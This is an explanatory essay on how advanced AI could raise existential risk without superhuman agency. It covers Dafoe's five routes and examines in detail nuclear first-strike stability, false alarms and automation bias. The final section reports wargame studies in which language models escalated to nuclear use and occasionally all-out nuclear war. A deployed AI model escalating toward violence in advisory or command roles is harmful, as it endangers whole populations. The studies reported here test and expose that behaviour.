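# How advanced AI could raise existential risk through nuclear war, shifts of power, lost labour, manipulation and competition

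## How can AI raise existential risk without being the agent that causes the catastrophe?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, by pursuing its own goals and defeating human attempts to stop it. AI could also change the conditions under which people, companies and states act, making such a catastrophe more likely even if no machine seeks one. Much of the literature on extreme risk from AI concerns the first possibility. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) argued that the second deserves attention too, and he listed five routes from AI to existential risk that do not involve a machine outwitting humanity.

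### Existential risks and risk factors

The usual definitions come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which describes existential risks as risks "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of that potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover or a dystopia they can never escape. The definition is deliberately strict, so a new dark age, however terrible, doesn't count if people eventually recover.

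"Potential" is ambiguous, though. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys rival definitions, including some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The choice hardly matters for an asteroid, but it does for slow political harms. For example, the subjects of a world dictatorship might be able to overthrow it in principle but almost certainly never do so. On one reading, humanity would still have its potential, even though the expected value of its future would have collapsed.

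A risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. The term is Ord's, and the standard example is a war between great powers. Such a war might leave humanity's long-term prospects intact, but *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) points out that it could push the countries involved to use weapons of mass destruction or fund the invention of worse ones. Dafoe draws a comparison with cancer prevention, where a policy against smoking can do more good than investment in chemotherapy.

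Great-power war may be a large risk factor. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord guessed that ruling out great-power war for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over that time. Since he puts the total at one in six, that would be a reduction of about one in sixty, far more than the whole risk from asteroids. These figures are one person's judgment, not measurements.

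Ord cautioned that risk factors overlap, so removing one reduces what removing another would achieve, and their shares of existential risk need not add up to one. He also called the concept dangerous, because almost anything good for society, such as better education, probably lowers existential risk a little, and people could relabel whatever work they already preferred as existential risk reduction. The same caution applies to AI. Anyone arguing that AI raises existential risk by making some problem worse also has to show that the problem contributes a significant amount of existential risk.

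### Accidents, misuse and structure

Discussions of harm from AI commonly divide it into misuse and accidents. Misuse occurs when a person uses a system unethically, for example to produce fake videos for political disruption. An accident occurs when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, the bad user or the faulty machine, when the series of causes is often much longer.

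The combustion engine is Dafoe's example of what the labels miss. Engines worked as their designers intended and most owners used them innocently, but the engines still contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to find any one person or group whose malice or negligence produced those results, and one driver staying at home would not have changed them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe roughly propose testing whether the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently, as they think it would in many situations. They suggest that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

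Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to turn a crisis into a general war that few had wanted. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but similar reasoning applies to AI. If AI made it possible to track missiles and submarines that had been safely hidden, even a defensively minded state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost its forces. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system took part in it.

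Incentives also shape how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

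The Uber crash is hard to classify as an accident, misuse or a structural risk. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, this is because structure is a perspective on any risk, not a third category. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, but it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. A reader objected to describing the crash simply as an accident, since the engineers had decided to put appearances ahead of safety. The author replied that "accident" was only part of the description, and that failures often mix malice, incompetence and incentives.

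That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely heavily on the categories. "Structural risk" is still a useful term for harm that arises mainly because a technology changes incentives and institutions, and that can't be blamed on a single misuse or accident.

### Three perspectives on AI, and one premise left out

Dafoe's 2020 essay separates three perspectives on what AI is, which lead to different expectations of it. From the superintelligence perspective, the central problem is an AI agent with cognitive abilities vastly beyond those of humans. The ecology perspective envisions many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. On their own or with people, these systems collectively exceed what humans could otherwise do. The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. From this perspective, even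 mundane systems matter, because they can lower the cost of surveillance, reduce workers' share of income, shift military power or unsettle nuclear deterrence. Dafoe thought this perspective was the closest to that of most economists and policy analysts.

Dafoe's central claim is that superintelligence is sufficient for existential risk from AI but not necessary. A superintelligent agent would be enough to put humanity's future in danger, whether or not a catastrophe followed, but AI could also create that danger in at least one other way. A single working example would show that superintelligence isn't necessary, but not how much risk the other routes carry. Dafoe suggested that their risk could be comparably high but spread over a wider range of scenarios, and he gave no estimate of his own.

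The premise in dispute is superhuman agency, which is an AI system's pursuit of its own goals with planning and skill beyond those of humans. This is narrower than "powerful AI" because it requires the goals as well as the skill. Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter, also titled *AI Governance*, places intelligent technologies on a spectrum from tools, such as an abacus, to agents, which behave like coherent goal-seeking entities. A program that finds submarines in sensor data better than any human analyst has superhuman skill at one task but no goals of its own, so an argument that does not assume superhuman agency can still include such a program.

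Leaving superhuman agency out of the premises tests how much of the case for existential risk survives without its most disputed assumption. It is not a forecast that such systems will not come, and Dafoe took the superintelligence perspective seriously. If some of the case does survive, people who find superintelligence far-fetched still have reason to worry. The exercise is also useful to people who expect superintelligence, because these routes would shape the politics and economics of the world in which it arrived.

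Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen go further than Dafoe. They hypothesise that some causal paths to existential risk require only effects of AI that researchers have already documented, not hypothetical future capabilities. They mostly set aside the ways in which AI could reduce existential risk. Dafoe's claim is weaker, though it still has critics. It concerns "advanced AI", by which he meant systems substantially more capable than those of 2020, and such systems can be very capable without being superhuman agents.

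### The five routes

In the order in which Dafoe listed them in 2020, the routes are these:

1. Nuclear instability: advances in sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons could make nuclear war more likely, by exposing forces that states rely on for retaliation or by speeding up escalation.
2. Power transitions, uncertainty and turbulence: AI could shift power between states, and between groups within them, so that old bargains break down and a major war becomes more likely.
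3. Inequality, labour displacement and authoritarianism: AI could make human work less valuable and surveillance cheaper, and in the extreme could support a lasting global totalitarianism.
4. Loss of epistemic security: manipulation and polarisation could weaken a society's ability to produce, share and act on reliable information, and with it the ability to govern AI competently.
5. Value erosion through competition: rivals who sacrifice safety, privacy or equality for an advantage could beat those who do not, until the things people care about disappear.

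Dafoe introduced the list as pathways to existential risk "or existential risk factors". Damage to public reasoning is a risk factor because it would not destroy humanity's potential by itself but could leave governments less able to deal with something that would. A permanent global tyranny would already be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. Several of the routes could lead to an existential catastrophe directly or act as risk factors. For example, a nuclear war might be the catastrophe, or it might leave the survivors less able to cope with a later disaster. Evidence for one outcome may give little support to the other, and both require showing that the harm would be severe and lasting enough.

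Dafoe's later handbook chapter draws on the 2020 essay and regroups its material into four clusters. Great-power war now covers both nuclear escalation and shifts of power. The cluster on inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism includes the damage to public communication, and value erosion remains separate. The fourth cluster, which is new, covers control, alignment and political order. It concerns how to make AI systems do what people intend, which Dafoe compares with the older problem of controlling armies, corporations and political parties. He expects the two problems to become entangled as AI makes some of those organisations more powerful. The 2020 list better suits an argument that sets superhuman agency aside, because the control cluster brings back the risk from goal-seeking machines.

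### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how a risk factor works. The numbers are invented. Suppose that over some period the chance of a great-power war is 20%, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 2% if the war happens, and that it is 0.5% if it does not. Total risk is the sum over the two cases:

total risk = P(war) × P(catastrophe given war) + P(no war) × P(catastrophe given no war)

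= 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 0.4% + 0.4% = 0.8%

Suppose that AI raises the chance of war to 25% and changes nothing else. Total risk becomes 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.5% = 0.875%. This is an increase of 0.075 percentage points, a little over 9% of the original risk, even though no AI system has attacked anyone. The increase equals the five extra percentage points of war risk multiplied by the gap between existential risk with war (2%) and without it (0.5%). If that gap were zero, doubling the chance of war would still be terrible, but it would not change existential risk.

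The inputs to this calculation are hard to know, and the example leaves a good deal out. It holds the two conditional risks fixed, though AI could change them as well. AI might make a war deadlier, which would raise the 2% risk. It might also reduce the peacetime risk, for example by speeding up vaccine development. If the peacetime risk fell from 0.5% to 0.4% while the chance of war rose to 25%, and the wartime risk stayed at 2%, total risk would still be 0.8%.

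The example also assumes that the war causes the whole gap between 2% and 0.5%. Part of the gap could come from the mistrust that leads states to fight, which may also stop them from cooperating against pandemics and would remain even if the war were prevented. The example leaves out the other four routes, too. They may share causes with this one, so adding up five separate increases could count some of the risk twice.

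Long chains of events can also be very unlikely. If a route needs two independent disasters, each with a one in a hundred chance, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see such double catastrophes adding much to the total risk unless one disaster makes the other considerably more likely, though he was open to being proved wrong.

The example also doesn't specify what kind of catastrophe follows the war. Ord's own estimates for the next hundred years, which Dafoe reproduces, give nuclear war a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, engineered pandemics one in 30, and unaligned AI one in ten. If great-power war really accounts for about one in sixty, nuclear war can supply only a small part of that. The rest has to come through other dangers, of which unaligned AI is the largest. Ord's figure for AI may include some cases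 without a takeover. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, quotes a passage in which he also mentions a "slow slide" into a future that AI systems control. But he finds a system seizing control the most plausible danger. So part of great-power war's apparent importance as a risk factor may depend on superhuman agency. An argument without that premise could count only the part of the invented 2% that ends in nuclear devastation, an engineered pandemic, a permanent tyranny or some other disaster that people could bring about themselves.

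## Could AI make a disarming nuclear first strike seem possible?

Nuclear-armed states deter attack mainly by threatening to retaliate. No missile defence can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so each state tries to convince its rivals that enough of its weapons would survive one, receive an order to fire and reach their targets. Strategists call this ability to retaliate second-strike capability. While both sides have it, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for either. The first of Dafoe's five routes begins with the possibility that AI could take this capability away, or make a government believe it soon would.

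A disarming first strike aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to defeat a retaliatory strike. An attacker could find and destroy the opponent's weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. It could disable the nuclear command system (the sensors, communications and procedures leaders use to detect attacks and order nuclear strikes). Or it could intercept surviving missiles. AI could help with all three, but analysts disagree about how much.

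Experts already disagreed in 2017, when the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, reported that participants thought AI could severely weaken stability but disagreed about how. In the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let states track and target each other's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on using neural networks to generate realistic fakes, thought that states could fool such systems and keep their launchers hidden. These were the opinions of small groups rather than test results. Geist and Lohn focused on AI that is very capable but still fallible, and gave superintelligence little attention because it would change far more than nuclear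 strategy.

### What a disarming strike would require

To disarm a state, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and the attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is 100 × (1 − p), and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

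| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher has less than a 1% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99% chance for each, at least one launcher probably survives.

Missile defence can make up part of the difference. If the attacker destroyed 95% of the launchers and its defences then stopped 80% of the remaining missiles, each launcher's chance of landing a missile would fall from 5% to 1%. The result would be the same as in the 99% row, with one missile getting through on average and a 37% chance that none did. An attacker that is good at several tasks therefore doesn't need to be nearly perfect at any one of them.

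The assumption that failures are independent also matters, because they would probably cluster. A single type of decoy, for example, might fool the tracking system everywhere. In the extreme case, where the whole attack either works or fails, a 95% success rate would mean a 95% chance of destroying every launcher and a 5% chance of facing all 100 missiles. The average number of surviving missiles would still be five. The attacker would be risking its cities on the 95% estimate, and as Winter-Levy and Lalwani stressed, no state can rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine and launcher to test it.

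How many weapons would have to survive a first strike for it to count as a failure is a political question. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. The other school, known as damage limitation, has long shaped American policy. Its supporters see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On that view, AI could matter a good deal even if it never made a perfect strike possible.

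### Finding launchers on land

Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting or in tunnels and move at night. Finding these trucks is hard partly because there is too much data to go through. Winter-Levy said that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. Rivals could train image-recognition software on pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing. Combining data from several kinds of sensor, known as sensor fusion, could then shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bomb.

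Software can only work with what the sensors collect, though. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculated that satellites with ordinary cameras can see the ground only about 30% of the time because of darkness and cloud. Radar works at night and in bad weather, but radar satellites used to cost too much. A 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office put the marginal cost of a suitable one at about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study, so matching the coverage of one would take about a hundred, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Still, Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

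The attacker would then have to interpret the images, and the defender can cause errors with camouflage, decoys and radar jamming. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked like a common lorry. According to Fetter and Sankaran, no one could have picked it out among hundreds of thousands of real lorries, even with the sharpest satellite images. AI can also help the defender, for example by generating decoy radio transmissions that resemble those of a real launcher. States may keep their best deceptions for wartime, when an attacker would have little time to retrain its software.

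An attacker that finds a mobile launcher must also hit it before it moves too far. After ten minutes, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to ten kilometres from its last known position. That gives a search area of about 314 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would rule out much of it. Doubling the delay makes the area four times as large. In a RAND model described by Geist and Lohn, covering one launcher took three large submarine-launched warheads with a ten-minute flight time. With cruise missiles fired from close by, one or two warheads would be enough. Better image recognition would not remove the need to move weapons near the launchers, where the defender might see them.

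Despite these difficulties, there is still disagreement about how vulnerable mobile missiles are. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned that the United States and others were increasingly able to attack nuclear forces, even mobile ones. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) objected that existing studies assumed states would operate their launchers badly, and so vastly underestimated how hard the launchers are to track. Both could be right. Surveillance is improving, and a state that keeps its launchers near their bases or moves them predictably may already be vulnerable. But the defender can fix much of this without advanced technology, while the attacker needs something close to what the bottom rows of the table describe.

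### Finding submarines

Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and hides in background noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Stefanick writes that the range at which submarines can hear each other seems to be shrinking despite better sonar and signal processing.

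AI can search sonar recordings for faint patterns that people would miss. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Australia, Britain and the United States planned to use it on P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from sonar buoys. But setting any detector to miss fewer submarines also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten submarines are hiding somewhere in a million patches of ocean. A system that detects 99% of submarines and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the empty patches would produce about ten real detections and a thousand false ones. Investigating them all would take time, during which the submarines would keep moving.

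The most direct recent evidence is *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), a study in *International Security* by Eli Sanchez of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sanchez examined the technologies that analysts most often suggest could expose missile submarines. Only one, the use of AI to process passive sonar (which listens without sending out sound), offered a real improvement in detection, and he judged that improvement incremental. He considers a threat to these submarines highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

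Sanchez's seminar abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains why the alternatives fell short. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what he considers plausible in the foreseeable future. Sanchez used order-of-magnitude calculations and unclassified research, which work well for rejecting ideas that fall short by a factor of a thousand but cannot exclude a secret advance in sonar processing.

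His reassurance also applies to submarines that are survivable now, and some countries' submarines may not be. During the Cold War the United States became good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Cote (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concludes that American missile submarines proved survivable but Soviet ones did not. Winter-Levy thinks the American advantage was real but never large enough for a disarming strike.

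Russian and Chinese submarines are still easier for American submarines to detect, according to Stefanick, so they stay near home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. He expects new sensors to help protect these submarines more than they help hunters find them, because equipment is easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than in distant or hostile waters. He thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years. A single submarine that escaped could make an attack fail, since it may carry as many as 200 warheads.

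### Disabling the command system and stopping the missiles

An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire from getting through. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and underground bunkers. AI could help track mobile command posts, but it can do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, whose location may already be known. A cyberattack that blinds warning systems or delays orders is a more worrying possibility. Winter-Levy regards this as the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, but the most uncertain.

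He sees three difficulties for the attacker. Nuclear states protect these networks heavily and can use AI for their own cyberdefence. An intruder would probably have to stay inside a network for a long time, and if discovered could start the crisis they were preparing for. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network, only on a model built from incomplete knowledge. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation, because British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

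The same technologies can also make command systems harder to disable. Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing a handful of large communication and warning satellites with hundreds or thousands of small ones. An enemy could shoot some down without disabling the system, and the owner could launch replacements. Much of this would strengthen deterrence, although similar satellites could also search for launchers.

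A missile defence system would have at most about half an hour to detect a missile travelling between the United States and Russia or China, predict its path and hit a warhead moving at roughly 20 times the speed of sound. AI could improve the predictions and help to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on the decoys. Opponents have strong reasons to conceal that data, or to falsify it by behaving differently in missile tests. They can also add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, or avoid the defences altogether. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could attack a coast.

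### Could a large lead in AI change the answer?

Most of these countermeasures work only if defenders can afford to keep up, which *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) disputes. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth for the country that leads in AI, while its rivals' costs stay the same. That country could then build enormous fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors at the same time.

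Pimpale's central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence loses on cost. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defence would win, but that would be a hundredfold reduction. He forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would only make the two prices equal. A much richer country might still be able to win at that price.

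Pimpale's evidence for even a tenfold reduction in costs is weak. He examined the accounts of two rocket-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28–48% of their spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI eliminated both, 31–51% of the spending would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks these are possible because design and testing make some components cost far more than their materials, but he doesn't show that the savings add up to a factor of ten.

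The physics is a more serious problem for Pimpale's case. He expects radar satellites to detect the wakes of moving submarines and lasers to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable surface waves, in which case cheaper radar satellites would not help. A fast, shallow submarine might be visible, but only if the radar operator already knew where to look. Sanchez rejects both satellites and lasers as realistic ways to find missile submarines.

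Winter-Levy and Lalwani also take seriously the possibility of a large lead in AI, but they focus on how quickly it could emerge. If one country's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt, the rivals' weapons could be vulnerable for periods, and a very rapid jump in AI capabilities would make this more likely. Rivals would get some warning from visible projects, such as filling the ocean with sensors, but might get none from software that suddenly extracted more from existing intelligence. Even then, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect governments to take time to test such software and change their plans, and they doubt that a president would stake the country on a program having found every Chinese weapon.

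Political restraint may be less reliable than some assume. Pimpale points out that accurate missiles with small warheads might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one. But he has not shown how the attacker would find the other side's submarines, and leaders who couldn't find them would have little reason to consider a first strike. His argument therefore justifies watching for a sudden breakthrough but doesn't give us a good reason to expect one.

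### When belief matters more than capability

Believing that a disarming first strike is possible can be dangerous even if the belief is false. Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system can undermine stability just by seeming effective, and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, likewise explains the nuclear risks that countries accept partly by beliefs about technological progress.

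A simple model shows how the ability to destroy only some of an opponent's missiles could tempt a leader to strike first in a crisis. Suppose the leader wants only to minimise the number of missiles that hit the country, and the opponent has 100. Striking first would destroy a share p of them, so 100 × (1 − p) would arrive in retaliation. If the leader waits, there is a probability q that the opponent attacks and all 100 arrive; otherwise none do. On average, fewer missiles arrive after a first strike when q is greater than 1 − p. A leader who believed that a strike would destroy 95% of the missiles would strike if the chance of being attacked exceeded 5%. If the leader expected to destroy only 50%, that chance would have to exceed 50%.

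Real leaders would also care about many other things, including the certainty of starting a nuclear war. They might consider five destroyed cities unacceptable whatever the alternative. But p in this model is the leader's own estimate, so an overconfident leader could be tempted to strike even if the true figure is low. Leaders who know the capability is weak would be much less tempted.

The opponent, however, cannot see what the leader knows and may overestimate the threat to its arsenal. Even then, striking first would make little sense in this model, because a strike could not disarm the stronger side and would invite retaliation. The opponent would have better reasons to adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. It may also let lower-ranking commanders order a launch, in case an attack cuts them off from the capital,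 or build more warheads. The first two measures make retaliation more certain but increase the danger from false alarms and unauthorised launches. Building more warheads is expensive and can alarm the other side in turn.

There is some evidence that states behave like this. Geist and Lohn describe Russia's investment in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads. Russia had once planned to replace such weapons with mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn think it changed course partly because it feared that the United States could find the mobile launchers. Silos are easy targets, so relying on them puts pressure on leaders to launch before enemy warheads arrive. But Russia was also worried about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed to the decision.

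Such fears could last even if the capability were weak. Studies like Sanchez's can calm them, but a government can't inspect its rival's secret software, and it has to plan forces that will serve for decades. The rival may prefer to leave it guessing, because a state that fears being disarmed may give way in a crisis. But a frightened state can also respond in safer ways, with better decoys, quieter submarines and more resilient communications. These fears are therefore a stronger reason to expect arms races and hair-trigger launch policies than to expect a deliberate first strike.

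Geist and Lohn suggest reducing the fear through a verifiable agreement to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. Each side could check where the other had put its missiles without knowing how good the other's AI was.

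## Could AI in warning, advice and command lead to nuclear war by mistake?

Under a policy of launch on warning, a state's survival depends on whether its sensors are right. In a nuclear crisis, satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch, and officers judge whether those signs are real. Intelligence staff summarise what the other side seems to be doing, advisers draw up options, and a leader chooses one and sends an order through the command system. AI could be used at every step. Even without any goals of its own, it could mistake something harmless for a missile, produce a misleading summary, leave a peaceful option off the list or, if a government allowed it, launch the weapons.

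### False alarms and the officers who check them

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly treated the report as a malfunction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgment. Nobody can be sure of that, because his superiors might have doubted the alarm too.

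The Soviet system did not use machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by programmers. Machine learning might recognise launches faster, but there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. If the simulations left something out, the system might misread it when it happened. An enemy, or a third party hoping to start a war, might also fool or hack the system.

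Future officers in Petrov's position may be less inclined to doubt what their systems show them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and so stop looking for its mistakes. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be a particular problem early in a technology's life, when people think it performs better than it does. If officers had heard that a new warning system was almost never wrong, they might pass on its alarms without question, and their commanders might decide that it needed fewer officers, or none. Later, people can instead distrust a system that has become better than they think.

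There is also a good case that AI could make war by mistake less likely. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that software can process far more sensor data than people can in the short time available. It might raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks, which would give leaders more time to think. It could also search a state's own command system for weaknesses before an enemy found them. The 1983 alarm supports this argument too, since a better warning system would not have raised it.

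An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects could interact. Suppose an old system raises one serious false alarm a year and officers catch 99% of them. On average, one false alarm would reach the country's leaders every hundred years. A new AI system raises only one false alarm every ten years, but officers trust it so much that they catch just 80%. A false alarm would then reach the leaders every fifty years on average, twice as often as before. The new system would reduce the danger only if officers caught more than 90% of its false alarms, even though they saw so few.

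A government could protect that human check by keeping a separate set of sensors whose data the AI system does not process, and requiring the two sources to agree. It could also run drills with false alarms so that officers get used to finding them. Better warning therefore benefits only a government that keeps paying for people who will seldom be needed.

### Less time to decide, and false evidence

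Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could all reduce the time a leader has to respond to an attack. Faster analysis by AI could restore some of that time. But if both sides use AI to act faster, each may feel it has to decide before the other does.

This problem is easiest to see with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each one. If two hostile navies had drones programmed to return fire, one drone could misidentify a fishing boat and shoot, a drone on the other side could classify the shot as an attack, and both fleets could be firing within seconds. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this kind of risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, and a stock exchange can suspend trading, but no one has the authority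 to suspend a battle between two navies.

Such a battle would not itself launch nuclear weapons, but it could lead to nuclear war if it destroyed a radar or submarine that one side needed for retaliation, or if a leader mistook it for the start of a planned attack. Both leaders could still stop to find out what had happened, and would have strong reasons to. Horowitz points out that AI has barely entered nuclear systems, so there is very little evidence on how these risks would unfold in practice.

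Leaders also rely on information that doesn't come from military sensors. AI can now produce convincing video and audio, and a fake recording could seem to show a rival president ordering an attack. It would only have to fool leaders until they decided how to respond. It would be most dangerous alongside something real but ambiguous, such as a large military exercise or a failed satellite. Leaders who know about fakes might also dismiss a genuine recording of the other side ordering its forces to stand down. Still, a government would normally compare a video with its radar data and intelligence reports, and could telephone the other side. A fake alone seems unlikely to start a nuclear war, though it could make a false alarm harder to dismiss.

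Accurate information can mislead when it is selective. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive. The results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer. An AI system that summarises intelligence could have the same fault if the people supplying its reports had already decided what the enemy was planning, and its fluent summary might then look like independent confirmation.

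### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are beginning to be used in defence and national security work. They could summarise intelligence or suggest responses in a crisis, so researchers have tested how they behave in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented countries and found that most of the tested models escalated, often suddenly. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

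*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models played six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

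The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Some press reports said that nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of games. Payne uses that figure for tactical nuclear use, but also for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The figure is safer to quote for signalling, because his count of tactical use includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities. A model could therefore be counted without firing a nuclear weapon, so the first column of the table may overstate how often the models fired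 one.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by Gemini's choice and twice through simulated accidents that changed GPT-5.2's actions. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that the enemy was about to attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. The accidents came from a rule that applied whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action. There was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace the action with one that was one to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the new action but was not told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and in each game a single accident turned its choice into an attack on cities.

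GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. But the scenarios also differed in other ways. Those with deadlines included a feared first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story.

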